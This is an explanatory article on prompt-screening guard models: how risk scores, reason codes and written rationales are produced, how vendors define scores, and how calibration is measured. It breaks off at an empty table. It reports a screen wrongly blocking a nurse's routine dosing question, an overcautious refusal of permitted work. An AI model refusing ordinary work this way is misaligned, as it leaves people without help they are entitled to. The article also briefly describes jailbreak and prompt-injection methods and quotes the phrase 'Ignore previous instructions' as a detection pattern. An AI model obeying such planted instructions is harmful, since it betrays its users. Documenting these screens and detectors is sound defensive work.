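# Risk Scores and Explanations from Prompt-Screening Systems: Calibration, Faithfulness and Evaluation

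## What prompt-screening systems return

A prompt-screening system is software that checks text before it reaches a language model and decides whether to allow it, block it or flag it for review. Companies use these systems because a model's own safety training does not reliably stop it from answering requests it should refuse. Many systems also return a risk score, a category label, highlighted words or a written explanation. Engineers choose a cut-off on the score, and moderators read the explanation before ruling on an appeal. Both uses require reliable output, but a system can return a reliable score with an unreliable explanation, or the reverse.

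### Where screening sits and what it looks for

An application sends the user's text to the screen before it sends anything to the model, and many products also check the model's reply before it reaches the user. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the documentation for one commercial screen, describes this sequence, in which the screen returns a verdict and the calling application has to do the blocking. Operators can also choose a log-only mode, which records a flagged prompt but still lets it through to the model. A flag in a log therefore doesn't prove that the prompt was blocked. Microsoft's Prompt Shields has separate "detected" and "filtered" fields, and its sample response shows a jailbreak with the first set to true and the second to false.

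Screens usually work with little context. Model Armor inspects each prompt and each response on its own, without the earlier conversation. A screen that runs before the model also has no response to check. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), this is why checks that run after the model tend to be more accurate, as the same guard can pass a prompt and then flag it once the response is available.

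Prompt-screening systems look for three kinds of problems. The most straightforward is a harmful request, such as one for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt written to defeat the model's safety training, for instance by asking the model to play a character who has no rules. Prompt injection puts instructions into content that the model reads while doing a task. Microsoft's example is a document containing an instruction to post a false security warning on the company blog. Vendors define these categories differently, so the same label from two products can mean different things. Google Cloud's definition of prompt injection includes commands that users type themselves, while Microsoft calls those "user prompt attacks" and uses "document attacks" for hidden instructions from third parties.

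### Four kinds of screen

Pattern rules, the oldest kind of prompt-screening system, are lists of words or text patterns that trigger a block. They take very little compute to run, and the explanation for a block is the pattern that matched. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, describes them as efficient and easy to interpret, but notes that they perform poorly against new attacks that match no existing pattern.

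Small encoder classifiers learn from labelled examples. An encoder is a language model that turns text into numbers for a classifier to sort, without generating any text. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes a guard of this kind in sizes from 22 million to 304 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 7 or 8 billion for many larger guards. The guard also marks the words meant to justify its verdict. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an encoder that returns a verdict, a harm category and a jailbreak strategy in a single pass, with accuracy competitive with models 23 to 90 times its size.

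Generative guard models write their verdict as text. The best-known design is Meta's *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023). The guard receives a numbered list of policy categories, the conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the verdict is "unsafe", lists codes for the violated categories on the second. Software can use the probability of the first word as a score. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) criticises the whole approach, arguing that training a model to predict one verdict word encourages it to rely on whatever features separate the two classes rather than learn what safe and unsafe text look like.

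Reasoning guards write out reasoning before they give a verdict. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, trained one on about 127,000 examples containing 460,000 reasoning steps. OpenAI's version applies a policy written by the developer, whereas a traditional classifier has to infer the rules from labelled examples. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), reasoning takes a lot of time and compute, and classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still perform better. In domains such as biology and self-harm, the company therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and passes the content they flag to a reasoning guard. The score and the written explanation in one log entry from such a pipeline can come from two different models.

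### A nurse's question and its log entry

The following case is invented. A nurse uses an assistant that her hospital has built on a commercial language model. She types: "What single dose of paracetamol counts as an overdose in a 60 kg adult, and when should we take blood levels?" This is routine clinical work, and nothing about it is harmful. The screen blocks it and writes this entry:

| Field | Content |
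|---|---|
| Verdict | Unsafe (blocked; threshold 0.80) |
| Risk score | 0.93 |
| Reason code | self-harm/instructions |
| Evidence phrases | "single dose", "overdose" |
| Rationale | "The user asks how much of a medicine causes an overdose. This information could enable self-harm, so the request violates the self-harm policy." |

The entry is a composite, and most products return only some of these fields. OpenAI's moderation service returns an overall flag and, for each harm category, a true or false value and a score between 0 and 1. It gives no explanation. Microsoft's Prompt Shields returns true or false without a score. Islam and Surdeanu's guard returns a verdict and evidence phrases, and GuardReasoner returns a verdict and a rationale.

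Readers can easily infer more from each field than it records. The verdict "unsafe" establishes only that a score passed a cut-off under some policy, not that the nurse asked for something harmful. The code in this entry is one of OpenAI's category names, and OpenAI defines the category as content that encourages self-harm or gives instructions or advice on how to commit it. The nurse's question does neither. Assigning it to that category requires guessing what the answer would contain and what she would do with it.

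OpenAI describes its category scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content of a given kind, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the content is severe. Whether a score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the prompt is harmful depends on how the vendor computes the number and how the guard performs in practice. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic decision to block. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model.

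Most generative guards choose a reason code after reaching a verdict, although the code reads as the basis for that verdict. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains that the guard first classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe, and picks a category only if the result is unsafe. The code therefore gives the best-fitting category for a prompt already judged unsafe, and the guard can pick one even when that judgement is wrong. Some categories also have very little data. Of the 13,997 prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for Llama Guard, 89 were labelled as suicide and self-harm.

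"Reason code" is an older term from credit scoring. The codes accompanying a credit score list the factors that most affected it, in order of influence, according to myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?*; code 14, for example, stands for the length of time accounts have been established. When a lender denies credit in the US, the reasons it discloses must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must name a factor it used, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. A harm category from a guard model looks similar, but the label alone does not guarantee an accurate description of the factors behind the model's output.

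Highlighting a word as evidence does not show that the verdict depended on it, even though it suggests that the prompt would have passed without the word. In Islam and Surdeanu's guard, one component classifies the prompt and another labels the words. The two share an encoder, so they have much in common, but the labels are not read from the classifier. Removing "overdose" may still have changed the verdict here, since guards can react to alarming words in harmless prompts. *GLiGuard* lists this sensitivity as a problem for future work, and Islam and Surdeanu give "How to kill a computer process?" as an example of such a prompt.

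The rationale is the most persuasive field because it reads like a record of someone's thinking. A reader may well assume that the system considered a clinical purpose and rejected it, although the rationale does not mention one. Vendors encourage this interpretation. In its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI tells developers they can review the model's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on the same models, published the same day, warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the developer's policy.

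### Thresholds and error rates

A screen's threshold is the score at which it acts. The hospital's screen blocks requests at 0.80. If the hospital had set the threshold at 0.95, the nurse would have got her answer, but so would some people making harmful requests. Google Cloud offers the same choice through settings called "High", "Medium and above" and "Low and above". It rates the risk of false positives as very low at "High" and high at "Low and above".

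Counting what happens at one threshold takes a set of prompts whose true status is known. Suppose the hospital has people label 10,000 prompts and compares the labels with the screen's verdicts (these numbers are invented too):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all prompts that are harmful (in this example, 100 out of 10,000, or 1%). The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts that the screen fails to flag (10 out of 100, or 10%). Many papers instead report recall, which is one minus the miss rate, or 90%. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of harmless prompts that the screen flags (198 out of 9,900, or 2%, including the nurse's prompt).

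The false-alarm rate, 2%, is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 69% (198 of 288) because harmless prompts heavily outnumber harmful ones. Papers on guard models tend to combine precision (the share of flags that are right, here 31%) and recall into their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is about 46% for this table. F1 measures how good the verdicts are at one threshold, but not how well calibrated the scores are or how good the explanations are.

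### Calibration and faithfulness

Does the number match the chance of being right? A guard for which it does is calibrated. In the standard definition, which Liu, Huang and colleagues use, a model is perfectly calibrated if, among all the verdicts it gives with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct, and this holds for every value of *p*. (For an "unsafe" verdict on a scale like the hospital's, the confidence is the risk score itself. For a "safe" verdict it is one minus the risk score, so a prompt scored 0.07 is one that the guard calls safe with confidence 0.93.)

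Calibration is a property of many verdicts taken together. If the hospital's guard is calibrated, about 93 of every 100 prompts it calls unsafe with a score of 0.93 are harmful. The nurse's question could easily be among the other 7, so her case alone is almost no evidence against the score. To check the guard's calibration at that score, the hospital would need many labelled prompts with scores near 0.93. Researchers usually summarise miscalibration as expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy. Liu, Huang and colleagues measured it for nine open guard models and found that the models tended to be overconfident.

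The reason a system gives for a verdict may not match what caused it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that an explanation can have independently of each other. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

Suppose the word "overdose" pushed the nurse's prompt to 0.93, and the guard would have scored almost any sentence containing it about as high. A faithful rationale would then be "this prompt contains the word overdose". That would look weak, but the hospital would know from it exactly what to fix. The rationale in the log is far more plausible, since it names a risk and connects it to a policy, but it would lead the hospital to revise policy wording that had played no part in the block. Jacovi and Goldberg make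 the same point with the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

There is particular reason to worry about explanations that language models write about their own outputs. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), calls them "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It argues partly that a model generates the explanation by the same process as the answer, with no access to information about how that process ran. It also cites studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. However, a wrong answer does not make the explanation unfaithful. If a guard misjudges the nurse's prompt, its explanation can still accurately describe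 what led to the error, which is what whoever has to repair the guard most needs.

A moderator cannot tell whether a rationale is faithful by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can judge only whether an explanation is plausible, since anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. A moderator who finds the nurse's rationale sensible has therefore learned only that it is plausible. They also argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and some input will always expose a gap between the explanation and the process behind it. A hospital can reasonably ask how faithful its guard's explanations are, and on which kinds of prompt.

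## How risk scores are computed and what vendors say they mean

The 0.93 in the nurse's log entry could have been produced in at least five ways. A guard model can derive it from the probabilities of two words or write the number as text. A screen can also take it from a separate classification layer, from the share of repeated runs that end in "unsafe", or from a list of weighted phrases. The result is always a number between 0 and 1, and a reader can rarely tell from the number alone which method produced it.

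### The softmax over two words

A generative guard such as Llama Guard is a language model with no built-in risk score, so software computes one from the model's logits. A logit is the raw number the model computes at each step for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The higher the logit, the likelier the token is to come next. The software takes the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" at the position where the verdict belongs and discards the rest. It then applies the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the two. Liu and colleagues scored open guard models this way, using each guard's own label words, which can also be "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no".

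Suppose the logit is 2 for "safe" and 5 for "unsafe". The risk score is then:

e⁵ / (e² + e⁵) = 148.4 / (7.4 + 148.4) = 0.953

Only the gap between the two logits matters, so logits of 12 and 15 would also give 0.953. A gap of 6 gives 0.998, and the nurse's 0.93 corresponds to a gap of about 2.6. Equal logits give 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 gives the same verdict the guard would write if it always picked the more likely of the two words.

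The score of 0.953 is the probability that the next word is "unsafe", given that it is one of the two label words. Training associates that word with prompts that people labelled as harmful, so the score should tend to rise with the chance of harm, but nothing in the formula makes it equal that chance. The formula also has no separate output for prompts that contain nothing to judge. When Liu and colleagues gave the guards a prompt of a single space, WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5% and Llama Guard assigned it 75.5%. Aegis-Guard-Defensive assigned it only 29.4%, giving a blank message a risk score of 0.71.

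Some researchers keep the other tokens. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards adapted to a local language, computes the softmax over the whole vocabulary. If the guard's first word is "unsafe", the score is that word's probability, and if the first word is "safe", the score is one minus its probability. If all the other tokens in the example above together add 20 to the sum, the score falls from 0.953 to 148.4 / 175.8 = 0.844. If the two logits are then swapped, so that the guard writes "safe", the two-word softmax gives a risk of 0.047, but the *TWGuard* formula gives 0.156 because it counts the probability of every unrelated word as risk. The formulas nearly agree when unrelated words get very little probability, as they probably do in a well-trained guard, but two papers can still correctly report different scores for the same guard on the same prompt.

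Scores from reasoning guards are harder to interpret because the guard generates several sentences supporting one verdict before it generates the verdict word. The probability of that word probably reflects little more than its consistency with those sentences.

### Other ways to get a number

An encoder classifier's last layer, the output head, has one output per class, so there are no other tokens to discard. The softmax turns these outputs into probabilities, as before. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has two classes, benign and malicious, and the risk score is the malicious probability, according to *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page for a library that runs the model. Meta names the classes only "LABEL_0" and "LABEL_1", so a developer who reads the wrong one inverts every score.

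When a classifier has only two classes, one number gives both the likelihood of harm and the classifier's uncertainty. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) presents a guard for Bangla prompts that uses several classes and scores the two separately. The unsafe score is the probability of the "unsafe" class, and the uncertainty score is one minus the highest class probability. The guard refuses a prompt if the unsafe score is at least 0.43, sends it for review if the uncertainty score is at least 0.45, and otherwise allows it. For example, a prompt might have a probability of 0.40 for "unsafe" and 0.35 and 0.25 for two other classes. Its unsafe score is too low for a refusal, but its uncertainty score is 0.60, so the guard sends it for review. A guard that used only the unsafe score, with the same threshold, would have allowed it.

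Developers can also ask a language model to state its confidence. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* (2025) sends the user's prompt to a second language model, which returns a score between 0 and 1, and the check fails if the score exceeds a default threshold of 0.8. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a similar check on tool calls, which are an AI agent's requests to run functions such as a weather lookup. Its example configuration sets the threshold at 0.7. In both cases the model writes the score as text, just as it writes any other word, and no formula connects the score to the logits behind the verdict.

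Stated scores may also bunch at a few values, and no threshold can separate cases with identical scores. There are signs of this in OpenAI's benchmark for the tool-call check, which uses 1,000 synthetic agent conversations, half of them with an action that the check should catch. With GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge in the test, recall was zero at a false-alarm rate of 1%. But it reached 80% recall with 98.2% precision, which works out at a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. Recall probably jumped so sharply because the model gave the same top score to most of the bad cases and a handful of harmless ones. GPT-4.1 mini, the default judge, did not show this problem and caught 98.6% of bad cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

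A fourth method is to repeat the judgement and use the share of "unsafe" results as the score. If an operator runs a guard 20 times with some randomness and it writes "unsafe" 19 times, the score is 0.95. *ProbGuard* (2026) applies this idea to the model that the screen protects. It samples several ways the model could finish a partial response. A judge marks each full response as safe or unsafe, and the unsafe share estimates the risk. The estimate is coarse unless there are many samples. With ten, the score can only move in steps of 0.1, and if the true share is 0.9, the standard error is almost 0.1.

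*ProbGuard*'s number also differs from the other scores in that it estimates the chance that one particular model will give an unsafe response. A plainly harmful request that the model always refuses would score close to 0, though a guard that classifies prompts should score it close to 1.

Rule engines are the easiest to follow. ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection* describes a detector that checks the text an agent passes to its tools against a list of weighted patterns and returns the highest weight among the matches. "Ignore previous instructions" has a weight of 0.9 and a web address has 0.4. Any text longer than 5,000 characters scores at least 0.3, even if it matches nothing. *prompt-inj-rs*, a small open-source scanner, instead adds the weights of the matching patterns and caps the total at 1. The sentence "Act as my editor and delete all the adverbs" matches "act as" (0.6) and "delete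 all" (0.55). These add up to 1.15, so the sentence scores 1.0, above the scanner's default threshold of 0.7. Taking the highest weight would give 0.6, and the sentence would pass.

These weights are constants a developer wrote into the code. A score of 0.9 doesn't mean that nine out of ten texts containing the phrase are attacks, and a developer can change the formula without changing any model. Protect AI's *Changelog* for LLM Guard, an open-source screening library, lists "new logic to calculate the risk score" in May 2025 and marks it as a breaking change. A threshold that a customer chose under the old logic could flag different texts after the upgrade.

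### Why training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Most training data for guards has hard labels, which mark each prompt as either safe (0) or unsafe (1). The usual training penalty is cross-entropy. For a prompt labelled unsafe, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the guard's score. The penalty is 0.693 at a score of 0.5, 0.051 at 0.95, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. It never reaches zero, so widening the gap between the logits always reduces it, even for a prompt that the guard already classifies correctly. The gradient that widens the gap is proportional to 1 − p, so it shrinks as the score rises but never reaches zero. For prompts labelled safe, training pushes the score towards 0 in the same way.

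Hard labels don't necessarily produce this result. Suppose ten people label the same ambiguous prompt and seven choose "unsafe". If all ten labels go into the training data, the total penalty is lowest at a score of 0.7, which reflects the disagreement, but if only the majority label goes in, it is lowest at 1. A model with billions of parameters can fit almost every training prompt individually, so when each prompt appears once with one label, little stops training from pushing its score close to 0 or 1.

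Training targets between 0 and 1 discourage a model from pushing its scores toward the extremes. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) trains StreamGuard, a guard that scores a response while the model is still writing it. For a partial response, the training target is an estimate of future risk from sampled continuations, such as 0.7. Only the finished response gets a target of 0 or 1. With a target of 0.7, the penalty is 0.61 for a score of 0.7 and 1.39 for a score of 0.99.

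Scores from guards in use bunch near 0 and 1. Liu and colleagues found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. This confidence is separate from how often the verdicts are right. Because few prompts score in the middle of the scale, moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 may barely change what gets blocked, while moving it from 0.95 to 0.99 could change a lot.

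### Vendors' definitions

Commercial vendors rarely publish the formula for their risk scores. Liu and colleagues left commercial services out of their measurements because the scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". Customers have to rely on each vendor's own definition, and these definitions differ even when the outputs look similar. The table lists the definitions from Amazon Web Services' *Score definitions*, Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, Check Point's *Guard Results API Endpoint* and the current guides from Google Cloud, Microsoft and OpenAI.

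| Service | Output | Stated meaning | Value that signals most danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, content and prompt-attack checks | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 | How strongly the content matches the definition of the check | 1.0 |
| Cloudflare, injection score | 1 to 99 | Likelihood of an injection attempt | 1 |
| Google Model Armor | A match at or above a confidence level that the customer sets | Likelihood of a violation | A match at "High" |
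| Check Point AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera) | L1 to L5 for each detector | Probability that the content contains the threat | L1 |
| Azure Prompt Shields | True or false | Whether the service detected an attack | True |
| OpenAI moderation | 0 to 1 for each category | The model's confidence that the content is present | 1 |

AWS gives the clearest definition of the six. It says its "severity score" describes the content, not the model's certainty about its classification, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean the model is 80% sure. The name "severity" is slightly misleading, since AWS defines the score by closeness of match. Taken literally, that definition means a mild but unmistakable insult could score higher than an ambiguous remark that would do more damage. AWS also returns a confidence score, but only for personal data, where it expresses how certain the model is that, say, a phone number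 is present.

AWS introduced the severity score in June 2026 for developers who want to set their own thresholds at each step of an agent's work (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows*). An older Bedrock interface sorts content into four levels of confidence, from NONE to HIGH. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, HIGH confidence in the hate category means a high likelihood that the statement is hateful. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilter* reference applies the same scale to prompt attacks. A customer who moves to the new interface therefore gets a strength of match for prompt attacks instead of a likelihood.

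The names of settings can also mislead. "High" is the most lenient setting in Model Armor but the strictest filter strength in the older Bedrock interface, where it blocks even content that the service classifies as harmful with LOW confidence. Model Armor customers choose the level in advance, and it need not appear in the result. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* shows that the injection and jailbreak filter found a match, but gives no number or level for it.

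On Cloudflare's scale, unlike most of the others, lower scores mean higher risk. Scores from 1 to 19 mean a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate one, and 50 to 99 a low one. Cloudflare suggests blocking below 20 to catch only clear cases, below 30 for most applications, and below 50 for strict screening. On the reference page for the field, *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, Cloudflare defines the score as the likelihood that a prompt is attempting an injection, then explains that a low score indicates a high probability. A developer who reads only the definition will block the wrong prompts. According to the same page, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, so an unscreened prompt appears safer than any scored one and passes a rule that blocks scores below 20.

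Check Point uses the same labels for detector results and policy settings. Its detectors return a level from L1, "Confident", to L5, "Unlikely". Check Point's *Policies* describes sensitivity settings from L1, which is lenient, to L4, which is "paranoid" and the default. A policy set to L1 flags only the most confident detections, while one set to L4 also flags the "less likely" ones. "L1" in a support ticket could therefore refer to a near-certain attack or to a policy that lets most things pass. In the product's Detect mode, which is for monitoring, the main "flagged" field is always false, regardless of what the detectors find.

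Lakera previously returned numerical scores. The documentation of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services, includes a sample response from a 2024 version of the product with a prompt-injection score of 0.999. Lakera's *Enhanced Breakdown Response* (2026) announced in June that the main response would include each detector's confidence level. Check Point says that the levels indicate a probability but gives no percentages. It compares them to the "paranoia levels" of web firewalls, which describe how strict a set of rules is. The labels look less precise than 0.999, but they may well be less misleading, because few readers will take "very likely" for a measured frequency.

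### OpenAI's three descriptions of one field

OpenAI has changed how it describes its moderation scores. In its older documentation, it called them raw scores and told developers not to interpret them as probabilities. This wording appears in a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, and in a copy of OpenAI's *Moderation* guide printed on 1 March 2023. In September 2024 the company released a new moderation model and listed "calibrated scores" among the improvements in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). OpenAI wrote that the scores now more accurately represent the probability that content violates the relevant policies. The current guide describes them in terms of the model's "confidence".

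The descriptions don't flatly contradict each other, since the 2023 warning concerned an older model. But "more accurately" only compares the new model with its predecessor, and doesn't establish how close the scores are to real probabilities. The performance figures in the announcement don't measure this either. OpenAI reported a 42% improvement on an internal test in 40 languages, and its chart uses the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how well the scores rank unsafe content above safe content. Halving every score would leave that measure unchanged, even though it would make calibrated scores too low.

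OpenAI also said in 2024 that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". The current guide warns that custom policies may need recalibration after upgrades, which is a reason not to treat the 2024 statement as a guarantee. Developers who read a score of 0.93 as a 93% probability today are relying on a two-year-old announcement, without a published measurement to support it.

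Developers also can't tell from the scores where OpenAI draws the line between flagged and unflagged content. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that OpenAI's service flagged for violence with a score of 0.35. Another user replies that OpenAI doesn't publish its flagging thresholds and that they are not 0.5. This is one developer's example, but if 0.35 is a probability, the service flagged an image that probably complied with the policy. That can be sensible when missing a violation is worse than raising a false alarm, but it means developers can't read "flagged" as "more likely than not a violation".

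### One "score" field for unlike outputs

Many developers never see the vendor's response because they call the screen through a wrapper library, which gives different products a common interface. One such library is Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail. Its reference page *Types* explains that every supported screen returns the same kind of result, with a verdict, an optional score and some other fields, so application code can swap one screen for another without changes. This lets a developer compare several screens in an afternoon. However, the library has to convert whatever each vendor returns into a number for the "score" field, where higher always means riskier.

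The conversions come from the pages *OpenAI Moderation*, *Azure Content Safety*, *Lakera Guard*, *Azure Prompt Shields* and *gpt-oss-safeguard*. Azure Content Safety is Microsoft's service for rating harmful content and is separate from Prompt Shields. The last column shows which results would reach the hospital's threshold of 0.80.

| Screen | What goes into "score" | What reaches 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
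| Prompt Guard 2 | Probability of the malicious class | A probability of 0.80 or more |
| OpenAI moderation | The highest category score | Any category at 0.80 or more |
| Azure Content Safety | Severity from 0 to 7, divided by 7 | Severity 6 or 7 |
| Lakera Guard | 1.0 for L1, down to 0.2 for L5 | L1, and L2 if the steps are even |
| Azure Prompt Shields | 1.0 for true, 0.0 for false | Every detection |
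| gpt-oss-safeguard | Nothing, since the model gives only a verdict | Nothing |

If the hospital replaced one of these screens with another and left its threshold at 0.80, its blocking policy could change completely without any error message. With Azure Content Safety, it would block only the top two severities, although the library's default for that service is to act at severity 2 and above, which converts to a threshold of 0.29. With Prompt Shields, the threshold would have no effect, because thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99 would give the same verdicts.

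A score of 1.0 is especially ambiguous. It can be a result of "true" from Prompt Shields, Lakera's top confidence level, or the maximum severity from Azure Content Safety. If a developer switches off Lakera's detailed breakdown, every prompt Lakera flags scores 1.0, whatever level the detector gave. A score of 1.0 can also mean that the library could not read Azure's reply. The library cautiously treats an unreadable reply as an attack and records the failure in a separate field, but a dashboard that plots only scores would show a network fault as a run of attacks scored 1.0.

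Taking the highest category score also changes what OpenAI's numbers mean. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, and a prompt gets 0.4 for violence and 0.4 for illicit advice. The library reports 0.4, but the chance that the prompt violates at least one of the two policies is 0.4 only if the violations always occur together. It is 0.64 if they are independent and 0.8 if they never coincide. The combined score can therefore understate the overall risk even when every category score is well calibrated.

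The library's documentation discloses all this, calling the Prompt Shields number a "binary severity proxy", and the library keeps the vendor's full response beside the converted score. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for testing AI systems, rescales 0-to-7 severities and 1-to-5 ratings to a common 0-to-1 range, and its documentation states that the results "can be directly compared". They can be compared as positions on their own scales, but it would take testing to establish whether a 0.5 from one scale describes content as harmful as a 0.5 from the other.

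### What the nurse's 0.93 could mean

Arithmetic rules out some sources of the hospital's 0.93. Bedrock's severity score moves in steps of 0.2, so it can't fall between 0.8 and 1.0. Prompt Shields and Lakera's levels can't produce 0.93 through the wrapper either. Azure Content Safety could if the developer averaged its four category severities instead of taking the highest, since a total of 26 out of a possible 28 gives 0.93. But the nurse's question would then have to rate near the maximum for hate, sexual content and violence as well as self-harm.

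If the number is a Cloudflare score of 93 divided by 100, the screen blocked her for a prompt that Cloudflare considers unlikely to be an attack. With a correct conversion, 0.93 would correspond to a Cloudflare score of about 7. Either way, Cloudflare's score concerns injection, so it could not support a self-harm code.

A rule engine could return 0.93 because a developer once gave that weight to the word "overdose". Every prompt containing the word would then score at least 0.93, including a nurse's dosing question and a request for help after an accident, so a score of 0.93 would show only that the nurse's prompt contained the word. A language model asked for a score would write "0.93" as text, and might write "0.9" on another run. If the score came from repeated runs, it could reflect 13 "unsafe" verdicts out of 14 or 93 out of 100, and the second would be much stronger evidence that the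 guard gives this verdict consistently. Under *ProbGuard*'s definition, 0.93 would mean that about 93% of the hospital model's possible answers to the nurse were unsafe, so the score would describe the model more than the nurse.

A score of 0.93 from a two-word softmax means that the guard gave "unsafe" about 13 times the probability of "safe". The same score from OpenAI's moderation service means high confidence that her text belongs in the self-harm/instructions category. Under the 2024 description, it would be the probability that a text violates OpenAI's policy, which may not match the hospital's own rules for clinical staff. The hospital could recover any of these meanings later only if it logged the score with the name and version of the screen, the original response and any conversion.

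## Whether the confidence of guard models matches their accuracy

If the hospital establishes that its 0.93 came from a two-word softmax, tests on labelled prompts can show whether that confidence is accurate. Several research groups have run such tests on guards whose weights are public. They mostly found overconfidence, but the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on the test prompts and on how the researchers ran the guard.

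### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A guard model is perfectly calibrated if its accuracy equals its confidence at every confidence level. Researchers cannot check this directly on a test set, because few verdicts share exactly the same confidence. They therefore sort verdicts into bins, such as confidence between 0.9 and 1.0, and compute the average confidence and the accuracy in each bin.

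A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated guard's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. With only two possible verdicts, the horizontal axis starts at 0.5, because a guard that is less than 50% sure of "unsafe" answers "safe".

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

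ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

N is the total number of verdicts, n_b is the number in bin b, and acc_b and conf_b are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose a guard gives 100 verdicts that fall into two bins:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 80 | 64 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.65 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

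The ECE is 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.13, or 13%. On average, this guard's confidence differs from its accuracy by 13 percentage points. There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable ECE, but Liu and colleagues treat anything above 10% as poor.

### What a single ECE figure leaves out

The formula uses absolute values, so an ECE of 13% could mean overconfidence or underconfidence. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) adds a signed gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. In the example, the signed gap is 0.89 − 0.76 = +0.13. This equals the ECE, so all of the miscalibration is overconfidence.

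Even without the signed gap, a reader can often work out how much of the ECE, at a minimum, comes from underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the guard's error rate. In *Safety Reconstructed*, for example, Google's ShieldGemma 27B was right on 98% of a set of harmless prompts and had an ECE of 12% on them, so at most 2 of those 12 points come from overconfidence and at least 10 from underconfidence.

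ECE also depends on how the verdicts are binned. Suppose the guard in the example had been right on 17 of its 20 less confident verdicts instead of 12. That bin would be underconfident by 0.20, and the ECE would be 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16. A researcher who put all 100 verdicts into one bin would compare an average confidence of 0.89 with an accuracy of 0.81 and report 0.08, because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. The choice of bins matters in practice for guards because most of their verdicts fall in the top bin. A bin from 0.9 to 1.0 groups a confidence of 0.91 with one of 0.999, although the first implies one error in about 11 verdicts and the second one error in 1,000.

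Small samples inflate ECE because random deviations in either direction count as error. If a perfectly calibrated guard gives ten verdicts at 0.9 confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy will average about 7 percentage points by chance. With 1,000 verdicts, it will average less than 1 point.

Finally, ECE doesn't measure error ranking, which is how well confidence separates wrong verdicts from right ones. The guard in the table is right on 76 of 100 verdicts, so its ECE would be zero if it reported a confidence of 0.76 every time. Its ECE would also be zero if it reported 0.80 for the first group and 0.60 for the second, but the hospital could then tell which 20 verdicts to check first, which it couldn't do with a constant confidence. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, is lower (better) for the varied confidences,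 at 0.176, than for the constant one, at 0.182.

### Nine open guards on twelve benchmarks

Liu and colleagues tested nine open guards on twelve public benchmarks. Six of the guards can classify prompts, and the other three judge only responses. The table gives ECE on prompts, in percent, calculated with 15 bins. The third column averages only the five benchmarks that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, and the last column covers a separate test on jailbreak prompts.

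| Guard | Average of seven benchmarks | Lowest and highest | Average of five mixed benchmarks | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
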